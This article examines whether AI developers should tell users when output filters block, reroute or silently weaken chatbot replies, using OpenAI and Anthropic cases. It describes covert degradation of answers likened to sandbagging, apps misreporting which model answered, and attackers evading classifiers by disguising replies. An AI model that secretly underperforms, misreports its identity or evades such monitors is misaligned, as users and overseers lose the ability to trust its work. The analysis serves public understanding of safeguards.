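# Should AI Developers Tell Users About Output Filters?

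## What output filters do and what can be disclosed about them

An output filter is an automated check, separate from the main AI model, that can block, replace or change a chatbot's reply before the user gets it. The term also covers checks on the user's request, since the same system often does both. Chatbot companies, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use filters to keep dangerous help, such as weapons instructions or working attack code, from reaching users who ask for it. Most filters rely on a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or flagged.

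Classifiers make mistakes, and users often cannot tell from a reply whether a classifier has intervened. Developers therefore have to decide how much to tell users about the filters. An explanation may help an honest user whose request has failed, but it may also help someone trying to get past the filter.

Filters are one of several ways to control what a model produces. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from changes to the training data or the model itself, and notes that developers can add filters faster because they don't have to retrain the model. Developers can also change filters quickly, so a public description of a filter can go out of date within weeks.

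### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, how a certain virus enters human cells, and attaches lecture notes. Classifiers start checking the input before the model writes anything. Anthropic's consumer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A paragraph in the lecture notes could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not.

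If the request passes, checking continues as the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then checks the reply as it grows, processing tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another) in batches together with the prompt. An earlier version checked replies without the prompt. Attackers got past it by having the model disguise its replies, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the question.

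Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen all traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%. If the stronger classifier clears an exchange that the probe flagged, the user receives the response unchanged, so a count of "flags" means little unless the developer specifies the stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement, in which classifiers read the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. It also describes real-time blocking of unsafe output in some conversations.

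Usually the student gets an answer. If the classifier flags the exchange, the system may block it before any text appears or partway through the reply. It may instead use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. For biology questions on Fable 5, that model is currently Claude Opus 5. The app then shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

A filter can also leave the model in place and send it a message. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page that publishes Claude's standing instructions, includes an April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt lists reminders, such as "cyber_warning", that Anthropic may send to the model, some of them because a user's message has triggered a classifier. The same model still replies, possibly more cautiously, and nothing in the arrangement requires anyone to tell the user why.

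A filter can go further and weaken a model's answers without telling the user. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card (the technical document that a developer publishes with a model) for Fable 5, in which Anthropic described such a filter for requests about building frontier AI models. The filter would "limit effectiveness" by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or attaching a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback two days after launch.

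### Refusals the model writes and blocks by a filter

A chatbot can also decline a request without a filter. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the model writes the refusal itself. In a 2026 post on preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI listed trained refusals, classifiers and offline misuse detection as separate layers of protection.

Training can also lead a model to give a partial answer. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an approach it calls safe-completions, in which the model helps as much as the safety policy permits. On a topic like biology, that may mean a general explanation without the actionable detail. Such an answer can look the same to the user as one that a filter has weakened without notice.

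Trained refusals and classifier blocks call for different responses from the user. After a trained refusal, the user can continue the conversation and explain the purpose of the question to the model. For classifier blocks, Anthropic's guide *Handle streaming refusals* advises programmers to remove or rephrase the turn that set off the filter, because continuing without doing so brings further refusals. It also recommends trying a different model.

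Software can usually tell a classifier block from a model-written refusal more easily than a reader can. However, Anthropic stated in a June 2026 billing guide that both returned the same "refusal" code. The later programmers' guide assigns that code to classifier blocks and lists model-written refusals as ordinary text. A customer who used the code to count classifier blocks would have needed to know which description applied.

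The model may have no information that a filter acted. The classifier's result goes to the software that delivers the reply and need not enter the text the model reads. Once a programmer has removed the blocked turn, the next request contains no record of the block. A user who asks the chatbot why its last answer stopped may therefore get only a plausible guess, and a notice from the developer's software is better evidence.

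### What a developer can disclose

Six separate pieces of information are at stake. The sample wording in this table is invented.

| Item | What it covers | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Automated checks run on this product | "We screen conversations automatically." |
| Scope | The subjects or kinds of request the checks cover | "Our checks cover malware and virology." |
| Event notice | A filter has acted on this particular request | "A filter stopped this reply." |
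| Reason | Why it acted, at least by policy area | "The filter classed your request as cybersecurity." |
| Error rates | How often the filter flags harmless requests or misses harmful ones | "The filter flags 1 in 100 harmless requests." |
| Detection details | The rules, thresholds, training data and signals behind the decision | "The filter blocks any request that scores above 0.8." |

A developer can disclose any of these without disclosing the one below it. OpenAI states in the introduction to the GPT-5.6 card that "certain conversations are scanned". That statement alone shows that a filter exists, but not which conversations it scans. For frontier AI development, the original Fable 5 card also named the subjects covered, such as the design of specialised AI chips, but ruled out notifying the user.

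An event notice can also come without a reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, programmers receive a refusal code, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation when a classifier declines a request. If the refusal fits none of the named categories, the category and explanation are both empty. Anthropic describes these empty values as normal and permanent.

When the category does appear, no error rate is given with it. Anthropic warns that benign security work can also trigger "cyber" but does not say how often. Its billing rules provide a little more information. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures few false positives. Biology is on that list and cybersecurity is not, so a reader can infer that the cybersecurity filter makes more mistakes, though not how many.

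Error rates reveal almost nothing about how a filter detects content. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which doesn't help anyone work out which phrases trigger it. They also published much of the system's design, including how they trained the probes. Publishing a filter's general architecture is different from publishing the exact rules and thresholds now running on a product.

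### Who receives the information

Developers already tell different people different things. A consumer using the Claude app gets the notice, the model label and a plain-language help page. The consumer can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation instead of moving it to another model.

API customers, the businesses and programmers who build products on a model, get more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the API blocks a flagged request by default and returns a structured category, but customers can opt in to a fallback to a weaker model instead. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a log of each attempt. However, for about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the weaker model. Those turns lack the marker that shows a handoff, so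 customers have to check the model name or the usage record to notice.

All of that detail goes only to the customer, who decides what the people using the final product will see. Anthropic's programming guide recommends a fallback so that customers can retry requests "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user". Someone using a hospital's chatbot might never learn that a filter had diverted their question to a weaker model, even if Anthropic had told the hospital everything. Any rule about telling "users" therefore has to specify whether it means the customer or the people using the customer's product.

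Developers can give auditors access that would be reckless to offer to everyone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the group tested OpenAI's flagship model with the biology filters switched off to examine its underlying dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had the filters themselves tested by researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, who examined Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after a revision in June 2026.

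The public depends on the aggregate data developers publish. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, asked whether AI companies should report how often they reject prompts and why, much as social media companies report on the posts they remove. Event notices can also help the public, because independent testers use them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results for Fable 5 on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. If the diversions had been invisible, testers would have had only the blended score of 22.0% and could not have separated Fable 5's results from those of Opus 4.8.

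### False positives and the safety margin

A false positive is a harmless request that a filter flags. Some false positives are accidental, but developers choose to accept others in advance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin.

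Requests can be pictured on a line running from clearly safe, through probably safe and ambiguous, to clearly harmful. A developer could put the cut-off where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic puts it earlier, among the probably safe requests, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its filters, because a jailbreak that shifts the cut-off slightly will mostly release harmless material.

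Fable 5 had the widest safety margin of any Anthropic launch up to then, so its filters caught more harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026 stopped one reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging requests more often. The biology filter was even stricter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which in its own testing cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

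A deliberate margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In the August post on biology, Anthropic counted harmless requests inside the margin as false positives. In its later account of Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which appears to exclude everything the company blocks on purpose. Under that definition, a developer could widen the margin, block more harmless requests and still report a lower false positive rate. A developer that publishes this rate therefore needs to include its definition of the term.

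Developers who publish a refusal rate also need to name the filter it applies to. Anthropic reports that its newer weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Those figures are for a filter with a narrow target and do not apply to the much broader cybersecurity and biology filters on Fable 5.

Even when a filter has a low error rate, most of the requests it flags can be harmless. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

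| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 flagged requests, 9,990 are harmless, or about 91%. The filter is fairly accurate by ordinary standards, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless requests is far more than 95% of the harmful ones. In general, if h is the harmful share of traffic, c the share of harmful requests the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests it flags, then the harmless share of all flags is f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + ch]. Cutting f from 1% to 0.05% in the example lowers that share to about 34%. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful and f stayed at 1%, it would rise to 99%.

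So a developer could truthfully publish either 1% or 91% as the filter's error rate. The chance that a harmless request gets flagged is 1%, but 91% of flagged requests are harmless. The second figure matters when wording the notice shown to a person whose request was just flagged, since a notice that implies bad intent would be wrong about nine times in ten.

Flags cluster by subject, so an average rate doesn't show how often a particular user will be flagged. If flags fell at random, someone who sent 100 harmless requests through this filter would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. In June 2026, however, a virologist using Fable 5 for work would have triggered the biology filter almost every time, while a novelist might never have learned that it existed.

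## What Anthropic and OpenAI hid, disclosed and changed

In June 2026, the Claude app showed the virologist a notice each time a question went to a weaker model. People affected by some other filters had to work out for themselves what had happened. OpenAI twice moved users' requests to a different model before its products displayed any notice, and Anthropic announced one safeguard that it intended never to show to the people it affected.

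### ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that sent some messages to a different model from the one the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the switching happened message by message and was temporary.

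Turley was responding to paying customers, who had filled Reddit threads with complaints, as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI had described its general plan for routing in an earlier blog post, but customers couldn't turn the routing off, and individual replies carried no sign that a switch had happened.

Some users then tried to work out the rules. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, lex-au identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that OpenAI had not announced, and compared messages that did and did not reach it. In one pair, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Both ask for a summary, but the second is warmer and calls the chatbot by a name. This suggests that the router was diverting messages with affectionate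 phrasing from people in no distress, though one pair can't establish how a classifier works.

OpenAI described the routing more narrowly in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), saying that it routed the sensitive parts of conversations, "such as those showing signs of acute distress". By then it was sending some of them to GPT-5 Instant, a quicker model, so that help would arrive sooner. The router may have changed between lex-au's test and that description, but users could not easily check because individual replies carried no notices.

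Turley did say that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked," but this only helps someone who already suspects a switch. Routing also works message by message, so if the question contains nothing emotional, the user's usual model may answer it and correctly name itself, even though a different model wrote the reply the user was wondering about.

### Codex rerouting, February 2026

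OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. The same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that automated monitors would look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. It warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted" while OpenAI adjusted the classifiers, but it did not say what the impact would be.

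When the monitors flagged a request, OpenAI sent it to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. A subscriber described noticing this on 12 February in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Codex had worked normally since the morning, then became much slower and "got very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model for a completed response, in a log that few users would think to open.

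OpenAI started the rerouting before it had notices in place, but it was already planning them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user passed on a statement that OpenAI would add notifications to every version of Codex, telling users about the rerouting and linking to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified security professionals fewer restrictions. Another person in the thread found the new model about three times slower than the previous one and guessed that the servers were busy. That may well have been right, but users couldn't tell from the screen whether the cause was a busy server or a safety filter.

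By the end of April, the notices appeared in both the command-line tool and the app, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Users still couldn't turn the classifier off. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. Rerouted users got GPT-5.2, which was slower, weaker at coding, and more likely to refuse anything related to security.

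Vaughan also collected complaints from Codex's public bug tracker. One user had set off the classifier while tidying up a user interface, with no security-related prompts, and another while working on a machine-learning competition. People can only report false positives that they notice, so visible rerouting probably gave OpenAI better evidence of its mistakes. But one banner that Vaughan quotes warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses without mentioning that a different model might be answering.

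### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Both of OpenAI's routers replaced one model with another. Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph of the card described a safeguard against using the model to build frontier AI systems. Anthropic rewrote that paragraph two days later, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) had already quoted the original.

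The passage began with a reason: recent models had become able to speed up their own development. Anthropic had therefore added interventions to make Claude less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare and feed in data during a model's first and largest stage of training
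- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that training over many computers
- designing machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

The terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through the safeguard would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it.

The trouble came from Anthropic's statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", unlike those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's output to train a rival model). Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but the methods described earlier, such as altering the prompt, would make it less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

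A rate of 0.03% is tiny for most customers, but it could have been much higher for the small group of organisations affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer (0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3). AI companies probably send far more than the average customer, and at ten times the average, the share would be 3%. Outsiders could not easily have checked the estimate, because nothing marked the affected replies.

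Anthropic had disclosed that this safeguard existed, what subjects it covered, roughly how it worked and how often the company expected it to act. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed in its February announcement of the Codex monitors. But Anthropic did not notify users when the safeguard acted, so they got no explanation of why a particular answer had come out worse.

Without a notice when the safeguard was triggered, the rest of the disclosure was much less useful. An engineer who had read the card and asked for help with a chip design would know that the safeguard might limit Claude's help, but not whether it had done so this time. A poor answer could just as well have come from a hard problem or an ordinary mistake. Engineers whose requests never triggered the safeguard would have had the same doubt. Engineers who hadn't read the card wouldn't have known to suspect the safeguard at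 all.

Programmers could easily have missed the safeguard on frontier AI development. On launch day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to Anthropic's API customers what a blocked request looks like. It listed three areas, each with its own category code: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. It did not list frontier AI development, presumably because that safeguard blocked nothing and returned no code.

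### Which safeguards were visible at launch

Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters were visible from the start, though some later accounts describe all of its filters as hidden at first. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post for engineering managers, wrongly claims that the Claude Code programming tool silently swapped models for requests on those subjects until Anthropic backed down. In the original card, Anthropic contrasted the hidden safeguard with the visible ones for cybersecurity and biology, and the press described the same contrast at the time. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity and biology restrictions sent users to a weaker model "with a visible notification", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* called most of the guardrails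 "very noticeable".

The mistake may come from how the API works for customers who have opted in to fallback. If the classifier acts before any text has appeared, the reply begins with the weaker model's answer, and no event in the stream marks the change. Bricken and colleagues call this retry "invisible", although the finished message still includes the name of the model that answered.

### The reversal and Anthropic's reasons

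Objections began within hours of the release. Goldman reported them from researchers who build open models and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Many objected to the secrecy, and some to the restriction itself. Goldman's article, dated the day after launch, also reported that Anthropic would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised.

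*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a fuller explanation from Anthropic's developer account on Twitter. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology did, and users would see this every time. API customers would receive a reason for the refusal, although those using server-side fallback would have to wait a few more days for it.

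Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly as well as safely. Users who see a notice from a safeguard can keep rewording their request until the notice stops appearing. A visible filter therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, and building one that does takes time. An invisible filter gives users much less feedback. Anthropic said it could target such a filter more narrowly and ship it sooner, "with very few false positives".

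On Anthropic's account, hiding the filter spared some honest users from false positives. If attackers can test a filter's boundary, the developer has reason to block a wide range of similar requests in case a reworded one gets through, but a narrower filter may be enough if they can't see the boundary. However, any honest user whom the hidden filter did catch would never find out.

Anthropic's argument was about timing. It had already disclosed that the safeguard existed and what it covered, and it did not claim that the safeguard could only work in secret. When it apologised, it did not withdraw its claim about probing, but it now gave priority to telling users: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The restriction on frontier AI work stayed, which disappointed Willison, who wanted the whole category removed.

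On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and explained its motive more fully. The company worried that Claude might help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it remained unsure how severe that risk was. According to the new passage, the fallback is automatic in some Claude interfaces, where nobody can change the setting and the software records an event each time.

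Users now get a notice each time the safeguard acts, but the revised passage no longer gives an estimate of how often that happens. It contains only an assurance that the safeguard "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Anthropic had good reason to drop the old figures, because they described a different mechanism, but it did not replace them. In the list of changes at the front of the card, Anthropic noted that it had updated the safeguard's behaviour but did not mention that the first version had been hidden.

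### After the reversal

When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that users "may experience more false positives" as it refined the classifiers. This warning followed from its reasoning about visible filters. Filtering became broader over the next month, at least for cybersecurity, but for a different reason.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension left users little time to see the new notices for frontier AI work.

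Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed nothing especially dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. It still blocked the technique, but it warned users beforehand about the extra false positives and promised to notify them of each block. Honest programmers probably lost more working time to this filter than to the hidden one, but they could see when it blocked them and switch tools.

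In biology, by contrast, the August update cut fallbacks by about 85%, and Anthropic described what had changed for users. Fable 5 would now help with lab results, symptoms and classroom biology, and would give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Anthropic had consulted internal and external experts on the classifier's new rules, but it did not publish the rules.

The 85% is a relative reduction measured in Anthropic's own tests. If 1,000 biology requests a day had been falling back, about 150 still would, but Anthropic did not publish the actual number before or after the change. According to the help page for Fable 5, Anthropic updated its own apps and platform on 6 August, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". Until those were updated, the same question could pass on one service and fall back on another.

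The frontier AI safeguard is still running. The help page now lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" (kernels are the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip). Pretraining pipelines, the first example in the June card, no longer appear, though that doesn't mean Anthropic allows them. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says it has also added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5 and promises to show users a notice of every fallback.

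The billing rules are also relevant to Anthropic's original decision to hide its safeguard on frontier AI development. As of September 2026, Anthropic listed that category, along with biology, among those with the fewest false positives. That is only relative to the company's other filters, some of which are very broad. Still, three months after Anthropic cited precision as a reason for hiding the safeguard, the visible version was one of its more precise ones. The original choice therefore looks like a way to save a few weeks or months of engineering.

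### OpenAI's notices since GPT-5.6

OpenAI redesigned its own notices that summer. With GPT-5.6, Codex users whose requests needed closer review saw a message about "additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the reply passed, it continued; otherwise, the user saw "This content can't be shown".

In the June 2026 version of its help page, OpenAI gave two possible causes. The request or the reply might have set off the check, or the account might recently have sent many requests that looked risky. In the second case, checks could run for a while on everything the account sent to the affected models, whatever the subject. A security engineer's request for help with a cover letter might be delayed because of the previous day's work. OpenAI said these checks would carry over between Codex and ChatGPT once GPT-5.6 was available in ChatGPT. It also offered a button to retry the request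 on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. It promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control", but this promise covered only the button.

By July OpenAI had replaced this page with a shorter one, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The new page also covered ChatGPT, but it omitted the explanation of account-level checks and the promise about silent switching. It is unclear from the two versions whether OpenAI had stopped checking whole accounts or had only stopped describing the checks. Either way, the engineer with the delayed cover letter could no longer find the likely cause on the page.

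In August, users began reporting that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber on the $200 plan posted data from the server's response that listed GPT-5.6 Pro as the model selected and GPT-5.5 mini as the model that answered. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, another subscriber gave the exact time of a similar switch on 23 August and said no notice had appeared. A third reported four days of silent downgrades before a banner appeared about suspicious activity on the account.

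OpenAI staff answered in the first thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. They said they had improved the behaviour and that the company may limit access to some models "based on account activity". They said they were "unable to provide additional details about these checks", then closed the thread.

The banner suggests a security check, perhaps against shared or stolen accounts, so this may not have been an output filter. For the subscriber, the result was much the same as a silent fallback. One user in the thread reported that ChatGPT still displayed GPT-5.6 Sol as the author of replies that the smaller model had written. If so, the app was giving users false information, which is worse than the missing notice in Codex six months earlier. The evidence comes from users' own posts, though several users recorded the same mismatch and OpenAI's staff did not dispute it. In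 November, OpenAI's general advice in *Troubleshooting model feature access* was that users "may" receive a notification when it limits their access. It listed possible causes ranging from busy servers to a suspected breach of the terms of service.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. OpenAI monitors its written reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by deleting something nobody asked it to delete. The system can pause or end the activity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A notice has to explain this type of intervention differently, because the model has misbehaved and the user may have done nothing wrong. If the notice said only that a safety system had stopped the task, the user wouldn't know whose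 behavior had triggered it. Astra's standard version also refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a user may encounter both a refusal and an interruption by the monitor in the same session.

### The two companies' help pages compared

The table compares the October 2026 version of Anthropic's page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the July version of OpenAI's page on additional safety checks. OpenAI's page doesn't mention particular models.

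| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects named | Offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, distillation, some frontier AI development | Cybersecurity, biological research and applications |
| Examples of affected requests | Several, including malware, virology, drug design and chip design | None, only advice to leave out unnecessary exploit or procedural details |
| Notice | A message that the model has switched, and a label naming the model that answered | A notice during the extra check, and a safety message if the reply is withheld |
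| Subject given in the notice | Not promised | Not promised |
| Off switch | For automatic switching, but not for the filter | None described |
| Way to object | "Send feedback" | Thumbs-down button, or Support after repeated blocks |

Anthropic's page is more informative about scope. Before subscribing, a biologist can learn from it that the company doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional research. Its warning about files and search results also helps users whose own questions were plainly harmless. OpenAI's page has one advantage in tone, because it tells users that a notice doesn't by itself mean the company thinks they broke its rules.

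Anthropic's off switch leaves the classifier running and only replaces the automatic fallback to another model with a pause. This helps users who would rather stop than get an answer from a different model, such as researchers comparing models.

Neither company promises to tell a consumer which subject set off the filter, although both have that information and pass some of it to programmers. Anthropic's API usually returns a category. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page, which covers GPT-6 Cyber, says its API returns the error code "cyber_policy" when OpenAI limits access to its specialist cybersecurity models. The role of account history is even less visible. Anthropic mentions on its Opus page that it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its classifiers but doesn't say what they are, so two people may send the same words and get different results.

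Users have only weak ways to object to a blocked request, which is where most would need them. Anthropic says feedback helps it improve the filters, but it doesn't offer a ruling on the blocked request. OpenAI invites users to contact Support if it repeatedly blocks a "clearly benign or authorized request", and asks for the exact message, the time and, if available, the request ID, but it doesn't promise a decision or give a deadline. Its more formal procedures deal with accounts. OpenAI explains on a separate page that a person who receives an account warning gets an appeal link by email. An API customer can ask Support to restore access before a seven-day restriction ends.

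Those API restrictions can affect people who did nothing to cause them. If a business hasn't given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over one person's requests. It is then up to the business to appeal, and its other users depend on it to tell them what happened and to object on their behalf.

Both companies also let some users apply in advance for looser filters. OpenAI has Trusted Access, and Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes suit professionals who expect to be flagged every day. Anthropic's life-sciences programme takes applications from organisations, so a student working alone on a virology question can send feedback or accept the weaker model's answer.

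## Three positions on disclosure

In the argument over Fable 5, people objected that Anthropic was restricting work on frontier AI and that it planned to do so without telling the people affected. The objection to secrecy could apply to any filter, and people have answered it in three ways. Some want developers to tell users every time a filter acts. Others defend hiding some filters, at least for a while. Under a middle position, developers would disclose that filters exist, what they cover and when they act, but would show only auditors how the filters work.

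| What users learn | Notice every time | Withholding | Middle position |
|---|---|---|---|
| That filters exist, and what they cover | Yes | In outline, if at all | Yes |
| That a filter has acted on this request | Always | Not if it would help evaders or hurt the user | Yes |
| How often filters make mistakes | Yes | If the developer chooses | Yes, at least in summary |
| How filters detect content | The main criteria | No | No, but auditors do |

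Developers can mix these positions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with some filters visible and one hidden.

### Tell users every time

Much of the anger at Fable 5 came from an expectation Goldman described, that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A user who gets a silently weakened answer may build on it, whereas a user who is plainly refused loses only one request.

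Jonathon Ready, a developer working on a travel startup, gave an example in *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor*. Suppose a developer asks Claude about a fault in a system for training a small AI model and gets a bad answer. Claude may have been confused, the developer may have explained the problem badly, or a hidden policy may have held back a better answer. Depending on the cause, the developer should ask again, explain the problem better or switch to another product. A developer who can't tell the cause may spend hours rewriting instructions that were fine.

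Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, went further in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". In AI safety, a misaligned system is one whose behaviour departs from what the people it serves intend. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, extends the comparison to sandbagging, a behaviour safety researchers already worry about, in which a model appears to help while deliberately underperforming. In this case the developer would have caused the sandbagging on purpose, and the user would have been no better able to spot it.

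The LessWrong post also describes the effect on safety research. Its writer talked to many friends in the field in the day after the launch. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5.

Outside evaluators would have had a similar problem. Anthropic's system card includes results on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very long engineering problems, some of them in AI research, such as designing new optimisers (procedures that adjust a model as it trains). Outsiders can use tasks like these to judge how far a model could speed up AI development. A hidden filter on frontier AI work might lower those scores in particular, and evaluators would then underestimate the ability that led Anthropic to build the filter. If the filter is visible, they can at least count how often it intervenes. For example, the card reports that Fable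 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark.

Deliberate weakening can also cause faults the developer didn't intend. According to the revised card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic monitored this and found no increase in apparent distress with the launched version. But if a similar fault had appeared later, customers would have had no reason to connect it with a safeguard.

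Users can't report a filter's mistakes unless they know it was triggered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article came out that week. It is unclear whether a complaint prompted the fix, but anyone who saw the notice could have sent one. According to the LessWrong post, years of such complaints have made Anthropic's classifiers more precise. With a silent filter, the company loses both the reports and much of the pressure to act on them. It could also widen the filter gradually, and users who noticed worse answers couldn't tell whether the filter had widened or the model had generally become worse.

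A hidden filter can also serve the developer's commercial interests. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that Anthropic's product range keeps growing. Harvey and Legora, which sell legal software, build on Claude and now compete with the legal features of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work agent. A customer can therefore become a competitor without changing its business. The hidden safeguard covered only frontier AI work, but the essay warns that Anthropic had accepted the principle of enforcing a competitive limit by quietly giving worse answers.

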